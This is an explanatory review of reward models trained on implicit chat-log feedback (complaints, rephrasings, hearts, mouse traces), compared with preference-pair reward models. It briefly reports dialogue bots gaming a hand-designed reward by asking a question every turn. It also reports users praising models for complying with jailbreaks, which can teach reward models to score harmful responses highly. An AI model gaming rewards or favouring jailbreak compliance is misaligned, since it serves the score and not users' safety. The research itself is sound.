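# Reward models trained on implicit user feedback from chat logs, compared with preference-pair reward models

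## What is a reward model, and what counts as implicit feedback?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that is higher for a better response. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use these scores to guide training because no one can write a formula for how good a cover letter is, and because training needs far more judgements than people could make by hand. The policy is the language model that developers train with the scores, or whose outputs they use the scores to select.

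Most reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one of them labeled as better by a person or another model. Since 2025, several groups have trained reward models on cheaper data from ordinary use, such as users complaining, rephrasing a request, thanking the model or copying its response. It is an open question whether scores from these models can match scores from models trained on preference pairs, and much of the answer depends on how each kind of model produces its scores.

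### From comparisons to scores

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to human judgements. They then train the policy to produce responses that score well, while holding it near its starting point. (Some authors count an earlier round of ordinary supervised training as a stage of its own.)

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, is the standard example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. Contractors preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

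Human judgement is noisy even under these conditions. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had been trained on about 72% of the time, and those of new contractors about 70% of the time. A reward model with an accuracy in the low seventies on data like this is roughly as accurate as one person guessing another's choice.

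Annotators in such a comparison say which response is better and never supply a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for paired comparisons, gets from one to the other by tying the chance of a preference to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero gives 50%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

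loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of annotators would pick A. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the loss is about 1.70, and the correction to the two scores is about 4.5 times as large.

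The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The loss therefore doesn't force a score of 3 on a request for a poem to mean the same quality as a 3 on a tax question. This is harmless when the scores only rank responses to one prompt, but it matters a good deal when someone wants to compare them with feedback that users attach to single responses.

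The formula also does not represent degrees of preference. Annotators often record that a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have added this information with margins and weights that they set by hand.

### Putting the scores to work

In the second stage of RLHF, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

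r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln(20), or about 0.3 points of reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. It also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

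Best-of-N selection is a simpler use of the same scores and doesn't require training the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a version that samples N summaries from a model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the reward can be written in terms of the best policy, as β times the logarithm in the formula above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the prompt term and gives a loss that developers can use to train the policy directly, with preference pairs as the only data.

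Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs made before training. In online DPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt during training, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same reward model to form the pairs. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 27.3% before training to 53.2% with offline pairs and 83.1% with online pairs. Online DPO reintroduces the reward model, whose quality then matters at every training step.

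### Signals that nobody asked for

Implicit feedback is any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that users give during normal use, without being asked to judge the response. Search engines and recommender systems have relied on it for decades, mostly by recording clicks. Chatbots give their users little to click on, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, and only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers have found other signals, which arise in four different ways.

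The richest implicit feedback is the text of the user's next message. A user may point out an error, rephrase the question, say thanks or build on the answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained *WildReward*, a reward model, on messages like these without using preference pairs. Users can state exactly what was wrong in such messages, but the text has to be interpreted, and at the scale of a chat log another language model does this.

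User actions are a form of implicit feedback that doesn't require interpreting language. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clicks, copies and skips. A user who copies a paragraph into a document does so for their own purposes, not to grade the response. Leaving the conversation also counts, as does returning the next day, although both are hard to attribute to any one response.

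One-tap reactions are hearts, thumbs and similar buttons under a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart.

Finally, passive traces are data that people generate as they read, such as mouse movements. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid online workers put questions to chatbots while software recorded their mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of their gaze about ten times a second. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. Reward models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely above chance. A classifier using features of the mouse and gaze paths reached 64%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, mainly on long answers, where people have to scroll.

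That 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the parts they then tested on. A classifier of this kind also needs a trace, which exists only after someone has read the response. It can therefore mark the better response in a logged pair, which is how Chang and colleagues used it to create pairs for DPO, but it cannot score a new response during training.

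Authors disagree about which of these signals count as implicit. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, although users give them deliberately, by holding a finger on the message and choosing the emoji. Chang and colleagues count thumbs-up and thumbs-down as explicit. Wang and colleagues classify ratings as explicit but likes as implicit, along with copying and sharing. Peng and colleagues describe chat logs as a source of implicit signals, yet two of their categories for follow-up messages are "explicit rejection" and "explicit satisfaction".

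Nearly all these signals were collected without interrupting the user to ask for a verdict. By that test, a heart or an angry complaint is implicit feedback, while an answer to "which of these two do you prefer?" is explicit. Chang's workers are a mixed case because they left their traces while doing a task that required them to choose. Knowing that feedback is implicit still tells a reader little about the evidence behind a result. Someone who taps a heart means to express approval, but someone who copies a paragraph may just want the paragraph, so a finding about one kind of signal may not apply to another.

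### From dialogue bots to reward models

Researchers were training chatbots on users' reactions before ChatGPT. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and bot reply. They computed rewards from the conversations using formulas they designed, rather than a learned reward model. These formulas used the sentiment of the user's next message, the number of times the user typed "ha", the number of words typed, and the length of the chat. Another formula rewarded the bot for asking questions. They then trained on the stored conversations, with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

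The penalty was essential. Without it, a bot asked a question in every turn and made each sentence the maximum length, producing output such as "where did you say to me?". The bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

Jaques and colleagues then paid workers to rate bots that had each been trained on a single reward. The bot trained on user sentiment had the highest total across five seven-point scales, at 15.4. The bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, which the team attributed to how rarely people voted. Each total has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the ranges overlap and the ranking is weak evidence that sentiment beats votes. According to a footnote, the trained bots drew warmer reactions from users than the pre-trained model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better.

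Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained a classifier to predict how users would react to a chatbot's message. They took 3.1 million bot messages from the public deployment of BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, and labelled each one good or bad by what the user did next. One rule labelled a message good if the user's reply had at least 20 words. The classifier predicted the label from the conversation up to and including the bot's message, without seeing the reply. It could therefore score a response that no user had yet answered, which makes it effectively a reward model, though not called one. Pang and colleagues used it for best-of-N selection, with 20 candidates per turn.

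Crowdworkers compared the selected responses with those of the unchanged BlenderBot. A language model labeled which responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What counted as a good message | Wins minus losses against BlenderBot (points) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (unchanged BlenderBot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
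| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Only the gains for long replies and joyful replies were significant at the 5% level. Selecting for any reply did not improve quality and made controversial messages more common. Pang and colleagues guess that this is because provoked users write back. The signal with the largest gain also made the bot less friendly, while selecting for joy halved the controversial messages. All four classifiers were trained on the same conversations, so the differences come from the choice of signal.

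Neither early project included a reward model built on preference pairs. Pang and colleagues compared their classifiers with the unchanged chatbot and with a plain ranking by probability, which gained 3 points. Those baselines are enough to show that users' reactions carry usable information about a response, but not whether millions of free labels are worth more than far fewer paid comparisons.

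The newer reward models use the same method with larger base models. Pang and colleagues built theirs on RoBERTa-large, a small text encoder from before the chatbot era. Han and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues from Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. Peng and colleagues also tested theirs on the benchmarks that developers of preference-pair models use.

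## What do users' reactions reveal about a response?

A reward model trained on users' reactions can learn only what those reactions reveal. Whether a user complains depends partly on the quality of the response, and partly on what the user wanted, how patient they are and whether they expect complaining to help. Researchers who have read chat logs message by message disagree about how much feedback the logs contain and whether it adds anything once a capable LLM judge is available.

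### Five types of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' comments on a response into one positive and four negative types. They counted only feedback that a reader can point to in the text. They left out cases where a user silently moves on to another question, since that user may be pleased or annoyed. In the hypothetical examples below, a user has asked for a list of authors sorted by surname.

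| Type | What the user does | Example | Cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again in other words | "List the authors alphabetically by last name" | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the response should have contained | "Are these sorted by surname?" | 24 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | Explains what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted surnames, not first names" | 18 |
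| Point out an error, without a correction | Rejects the response and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three authors read the first 300 conversations with more than one turn and discarded those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Negative cases outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, because users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it.

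Some negative reactions are more informative than others. A correction describes what a better response would have contained, whereas "that's incorrect" only marks the response as bad. If a user rephrases a request and the second response is better than the first, the two responses form a preference pair that nobody had to annotate. Requests for clarification are the mildest negative reaction, since the user seems to think the response was on the right track.

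### How common is feedback?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations, or about a third. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public log of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing them. The classifier labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations and found feedback in most of those messages, a far higher share than in the other two studies.

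| Who counted | What they counted | Share with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages, WildChat | 18% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 conversations, LMSYS | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Second user message in 74 conversations, LMSYS | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Fifth and later user messages, LMSYS | 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | Second user message in 34 conversations, WildChat | 88% |
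| Liu and colleagues | Fifth and later user messages, WildChat | 99% |

Sampling explains some of the gap. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the share was certain to be high. They drew the WildChat conversations at random, but there are only 34 and they are long. Twenty-nine reached a fourth user message, compared with 17 of the 74 from LMSYS. In a long chat the user is often refining one piece of work, and then nearly every message comments on the previous draft.

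Different definitions of feedback explain more of the variation between studies. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a typical example of implicit feedback, because the request implies that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues told the language model that labels follow-ups to treat a question without clear positive or negative cues as neutral. Under that rule, the request about the y-axis would probably count as neutral, as would a request that the user rephrases without complaint. Rephrasings and requests for clarification make up 61 of the 101 cases of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Without them, at most 40 of the 223 conversations (18%) contain feedback.

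A stricter definition of feedback can't explain the whole difference on WildChat. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of the classified messages by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous response, while 14% were related follow-up questions. Counting all of those follow-ups as feedback would raise the total from 18% to about 30%, still far below 88%.

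The high figure also conflicts with another result in the same paper. When Liu and colleagues tested an older detection prompt on their annotated conversations, it correctly classified 70% of the negative messages, all of the positive ones and 17% of the neutral ones, for an overall accuracy of 30%. Overall accuracy is the average of those three rates, weighted by how common each class is, so at least three-quarters of the messages must have been neutral. For typical chats, a feedback rate between a fifth and a third of follow-up messages seems more believable than nine in ten.

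Researchers also disagree about whether a follow-up question is a good or bad sign. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for more information as mildly negative, because the response left something out. Peng and colleagues suggest that relevant follow-up questions can show active involvement, and their final labels include a category for positive engagement, which their written instructions reserve for users who also show approval or interest. Someone who asks "what happens if we scale it?" may be filling a gap in a poor answer or pursuing a good one. One reward model could therefore learn to penalize the response and another to favor it, even if both are trained on the same log.

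### Can people and models recognise it?

People agree fairly well on what counts as feedback when they share definitions. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a second annotator re-read 68 of the conversations, and kappa was 0.65 for whether feedback was present. Where both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for the presence of feedback and 0.60 for its exact type.

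Automatic detection is much less reliable, but a training set of useful size depends on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the definitions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and asked it to extract passages of feedback. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the human annotator had found. Its precision (the share of extracted passages that were correct) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 58%. It assigned the right type in only 38 cases. But it never confused positive feedback with negative, and that distinction matters more for a reward model than the exact type.

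Some of Mixtral's errors were debatable. One user wrote, "I am interested to know how you work", received a general description, and then asked whether they could build such a model on their own computer. Mixtral labeled the question a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried dropping the five definitions from the prompt and asking only for passages that indicated how satisfied the user was. Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the human annotations. Many were the user's original request, written before there was a response. Asking the model to rate its own confidence didn't help, since it gave the top rating to 96% of its findings. The team then used the original prompt to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from 334,319 conversations. At the precision they had measured, more than half of these would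 fail to match a human annotation.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the conversations they had fully annotated, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. They report 42% accuracy at separating feedback from no feedback, and 55% at the harder task of distinguishing positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. These two accuracy figures can't describe the same predictions on the same messages, because merging positive and negative feedback into one category can't lower accuracy. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but the detector looks unreliable by any of them.

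Peng and colleagues used a newer and larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and counted only messages with strong evidence of an attitude. In their manual check, most of the model's positive and negative labels were correct. They don't report kappa or recall, so the strict rule may have removed much real feedback along with the errors. The strict rule is probably still better for training, because logs contain far more messages than training needs and a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

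### Praise and complaints with other causes

Even a perfectly detected reaction may have little to do with quality. From each of the two logs, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests whose responses drew praise, 1,000 whose responses drew complaints and 1,000 at random, and used Perspective API to score how toxic each request was. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. After reading them, the team found that users tend to praise a model for answering an improper request that it might have refused.

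Some users praise a model to encourage it once it has begun to comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get it to ignore its safety training. Liu and colleagues reproduce one such conversation. A reward model trained on that exchange would learn to give the harmful response a high score.

The kind of request also affects how users react, even when the request is legitimate. Liu and colleagues checked requests against seven criteria, including whether they were specific and called for creativity. In WildChat, 55% of the requests that led to praise called for creativity, compared with 24% of random ones. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise met fewer of the criteria than random ones did (18% against 31% on average), and many of them were jailbreak attempts. The prompt effect is the part of a reaction that comes from the request rather than the quality of the response. A reward model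 that learned this pattern could score every poem above every tax answer, yet fail to score good poems above bad ones.

These comparisons rely on the same weak detector. On the fully annotated conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it flagged as praise were praise. That many ordinary requests in the "praised" group will make it look more like the random group than it should, so the real differences may be larger than the measured ones.

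Users may well complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found such complaints in WildChat. But Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so most complaints in these logs have some other cause. The few complaints that follow correct refusals can still teach a reward model something harmful, because there is little other feedback on dangerous requests to outweigh them.

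Users also complain about responses that were fine. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then says it should be vegan. That complaint doesn't help developers answer the next person who asks for pasta. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to every user with the same question. It judged that 48% should. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86% of them. So about half of the negative feedback in their sample reflected one person's wishes. A reward model for a single user could learn from that feedback, but a general one would treat it as evidence of a fault in the response.

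### Does feedback add anything to an LLM judge?

Users' complaints in chat logs are much more useful when they add information that an LLM judge lacks, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request or whether the code ran. If the complaints only repeat the judge's assessment, developers can get the same information more easily by running the judge.

Early training results don't settle how much users' reactions reveal about a response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 8,400 responses that had received positive feedback. A human annotator who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 77% of the time, and GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred it 78% of the time. But the original had no chat training, so almost any conversations would have improved it. When the team trained on the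 same number of random chats instead, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original 75% of the time. Positive feedback therefore accounts for about three percentage points of the gain based on GPT-4's judgments, and four to six points based on two reward models used as evaluators.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly what complaints contain. They collected requests whose responses had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two new responses to each, one based on the request alone and the other based on the request, the old response and the user's complaint. They then used an existing reward model to compare the two new responses.

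Responses written with the user's complaint were preferred less than half the time. On LMSYS requests, they were preferred 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. The lower figures are easy to explain, because the original request doesn't show that the user wanted, for example, a y-axis label. It is more surprising that the responses still fell short of 50% when the reward model had the complaint.

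However, the design may have put the complaint at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint together with the old response, which a weaker model had written (most often Vicuna-13B, in the LMSYS data). A model asked to repair a poor draft may keep much of it, while a model that starts afresh doesn't have to. Because the experiment didn't separate the effect of the draft from that of the complaint, the loss could come from the draft.

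Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new responses of each kind. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. All the models in this table learned from responses to requests that had drawn complaints.

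| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, written from scratch | MT-Bench, written with feedback | WildBench, written from scratch | WildBench, written with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it hurt in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its score of 26.0 from before any fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the form of the questions is responsible. WildBench requests are detailed and leave little to guess, and a model that has learned to anticipate unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The training method would encourage this, because the model sees the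 original request but learns to produce a response that accounts for something the user said only afterwards. If it is repeatedly trained to answer ordinary requests for pasta recipes with vegan ones, it may start adding requirements of its own.

They also tried the simplest use of feedback, making praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. They did this with KTO, which trains on individual responses marked good or bad. Mistral's scores improved or stayed about the same. Vicuna, which already had chat training, hardly changed on MT-Bench, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Knowing only whether a reaction was positive or negative was not enough to improve a model that could already hold a conversation.

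### A reply that blames the judge

Liu and colleagues used a reward model and GPT-4 to judge which responses were better. In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is useful but that these evaluators don't detect its benefit. If users point out problems that the evaluators can't detect, the evaluators won't rate a response higher for fixing them.

To test this, they needed answers with known errors. They took answers by o3, a strong OpenAI model, to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model plant one error in each. That model might swap cause and effect, delete an essential detail, replace a name or number, or reverse a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint like one a user might type. Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. The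 team repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, after removing those that reflected only one user's wishes.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, evaluated revisions in two separate roles. As a checker, it received the complaint and assessed whether a revision had dealt with it. As a judge, it received the conversation and two revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision. The most informative cases are those where the checker found that the revision written with feedback had solved the problem and the other had not.

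| Result on real complaints | Large model | Small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem solved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problem solved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Decisive cases | 215 | 274 |
| Judge chose the revision that solved the problem | 34% | 54% |
| Judge chose the other revision | 63% | 41% |
| Judge called a tie | 3% | 6% |

For the large model, the judge preferred the revision that left the problem in place almost twice as often as the one that fixed it. It did better on the planted errors, choosing the corrected version in 55% of decisive cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. When the two answers were identical except for the planted error, it chose o3's original at least 96% of the time. The judge seems to have difficulty when two revisions differ in many ways but only one difference matters. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of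 tone and formatting, which appear to have influenced its choices.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suspected that a model is bad at judging the problems it is bad at fixing. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions of the planted errors. It picked the corrected version 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% of the time when it could fix it only after reading the complaint. If this pattern holds generally, users' complaints are most valuable where an LLM judge is least able to confirm their value.

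In the experiments on planted errors, a complaint that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate by 9 points and the small model's by 32. A complaint that only stated that the answer was wrong raised them by about 3 and 10 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the complaint, but reward models usually keep only a category from each complaint and discard its wording.

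The evidence from real complaints is weaker than it looks in the table. When human annotators repeated the checker's task on 63 real cases, kappa was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Everything else in the table depends on that check. Decisive cases are those in which the checker gave the two revisions different verdicts, so selecting them also selects the checker's mistakes. Where the checker was wrong, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. The team also had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's choices. In a small trial, people found such revisions very hard to compare because the answers were long and many required specialist knowledge.

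The test is also partly circular. The checker judged which of two revisions had dealt with the complaint, and only one of them was written with access to it. A model that follows instructions will do well on this test whether or not the complaint was justified. The examples with planted errors avoid this problem because their complaints are correct by construction, but a language model wrote those complaints, so they contain no information from a real user.

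Even if all its numbers are right, the reply is about revising a response after a user has complained. A reward model has the harder task of scoring a new response before anyone has reacted to it, using general lessons from earlier complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train any models. They do show, most convincingly with the planted errors, that an LLM judge can overlook a real improvement. That weakens Liu and colleagues' case against feedback and casts doubt on any comparison of reward models decided by an LLM judge.

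### What a mouse adds to the text

Chang and colleagues (June 2026) studied the same question using mouse and gaze traces instead of complaints. Reward models that read only the text were about 55% accurate at predicting which of two answers the study's 59 workers preferred, while the classifier with mouse and gaze features reached 64%. Two capable language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, did no better than the text-only reward models, at 53% and 55%.

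The choices were hard to predict because good models wrote the answers and the workers knew little about the topics, so neither answer was obviously wrong. Under those conditions, the workers' behaviour contained information about their preferences that the language models could not get from the text. Workers tended to read further into the answer they later chose and to spend longer on it. Feature selection probably inflated the classifier's 64% accuracy, which was 61% without it.

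Chang and colleagues then tested whether the extra information improves training. They applied DPO to eight small language models, using the logged pairs but varying how the better answer was chosen. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

| What marked the better answer | Average gain in score |
| --- | --- |
| The workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| A reward model that read only the text | 0.12 |
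| The classifier with gaze but no mouse data | 0.11 |
| The classifier with mouse and gaze data | 0.19 |
| The classifier with mouse but no gaze data | 0.35 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of the mouse data is unlikely to be chance. The mouse classifier agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, yet training on its guesses about their choices produced better models than training on the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which gave more weight to the guesses the classifier was more certain of but counted all the workers' choices equally. Part of the gain may therefore come from the weighting and not from anything the mouse data showed about preference. Human raters also found an improvement in a small check of 30 prompts on one of the eight models, but they rated the version with both mouse and gaze data, not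 the one with the largest gain.

The traces were far less useful for judging a response on its own. Some workers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 5. A model predicting these ratings from the traces explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers differed in how generously they rated, and rarely changed their rating within a session. When Chang and colleagues asked them instead to compare each answer with the previous one, they favoured the newer answer 70% of the time. Most chat logs are closer to this one-at-a-time setting than to the side-by-side one, because a chatbot normally shows its user a single response.

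## How is a chat log turned into a reward model?

Peng and colleagues built WildReward from logs of this one-at-a-time kind. Their paper, a preprint from February 2026 that appeared at the ACL conference in July, covers the whole route from raw conversations to scores:

1. Filter the conversations with hand-written rules.
2. Have a language model, the labeller, read each follow-up message and assign one of five satisfaction categories to the response before it.
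3. Change about 12,310 neutral labels to positive because the user praised a similar exchange nearby.
4. Correct about 572 labels where a user complained about a justified refusal.
5. Discard the remaining neutral cases, which leaves about 186,000 examples.
6. Train a model to predict the category from the conversation and the response alone.

Users supply the reactions, but the researchers and the labeller make most of the decisions that turn reactions into labels.

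### The conversations in WildChat

Peng and colleagues used WildChat-4.8M, an extended version of the log from the free chatbot service, but don't report how many conversations they started with. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) counts 3,199,860 conversations in the dataset's non-toxic part, dated April 2023 to August 2025. The newest model in that part is GPT-4.1-mini, so the complaints are about mistakes made by models that are now old.

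The service mostly attracted developers and other people connected to IT, according to Ai2, the research institute behind the project's website, so its users were not a cross-section of the public. Nobody needed an account, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the possibility that the set-up drew people with sensitive or disallowed requests. If so, WildChat probably contains more refusals, and more complaints about them, than ordinary chatbot use would.

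Some of the conversations aren't between one person and a chatbot. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Potts and Sudhof estimate that over 200,000 transcripts come from a group chat for the game Blockman Go, which someone had probably connected to the free service. Successive messages there seem to come from different people, so the message after a reply may not be from the person who asked the question. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes data from September 2024 onwards because by then programs were sending huge numbers of near-identical requests for tasks such as translation.

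Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations. They dropped requests that involve images, need a tool such as web search, or refer to a document the model can't see, along with trivial questions such as "Who are you?". They also dropped requests of fewer than five words, responses of fewer than ten words, and cases with more than 20 turns of history. Their published list of filters has no rule against duplicates, so a templated request could pass if it was long enough. Most templated requests were probably removed with the neutral cases, because the programs that send them rarely give feedback such as thanks.

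### From messages to categories

The labeller, gpt-oss-120b, receives the user's request, the response and the user's next message, then picks a category. The examples in this table come from the instructions Peng and colleagues wrote for the labeller.

| Category | Example of a follow-up message | Value in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
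| Neutral ambiguity | "What is the formula for X?" | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

These categories rank the user's attitude, and training treats that as a ranking of the responses. This is plausible for categories that are far apart, such as a rejection and a thank-you, but less plausible for neighbouring ones. For example, an impatient user may write "This is wrong" about an answer with one bad digit, which counts as a rejection, while a patient user may explain in detail why an answer fails throughout, which counts as a correction.

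Few follow-up messages are positive, so Peng and colleagues looked for more positives among the neutral cases. They reasoned that if a user praises one response in a series of exchanges on one topic, the responses near it are probably good too. They used a small model to convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for messages with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They relabeled a neutral case as positive if its similarity to a case with positive feedback was above 0.6 and the two were at most two turns apart.

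Peng and colleagues checked 20 cases by hand, and 90% supported the idea. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. The step would add about 1,200 wrong labels if the true rate is 90%, and about 3,700 if it is 70%.

The rule is most likely to fail when a user has to ask twice. Suppose someone requests a list of authors, gets a bad one, rephrases the request and then says thanks. The two requests are very similar, and the labeller may well label the second neutral because it contains no complaint. The rule could then mark the bad list as a good response. This may not be rare, since rephrasing was the most common type of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues also describe no matching rule for neutral cases next to a complaint, so the step can only add positive labels.

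The method also uses gpt-oss-120b to adjust for unjustified complaints about refusals. For each user rejection or correction, the model classifies whether the response was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. A complaint counts as unjustified only if both are true. If the chatbot refused a harmless request, the complaint stays in the data as valid.

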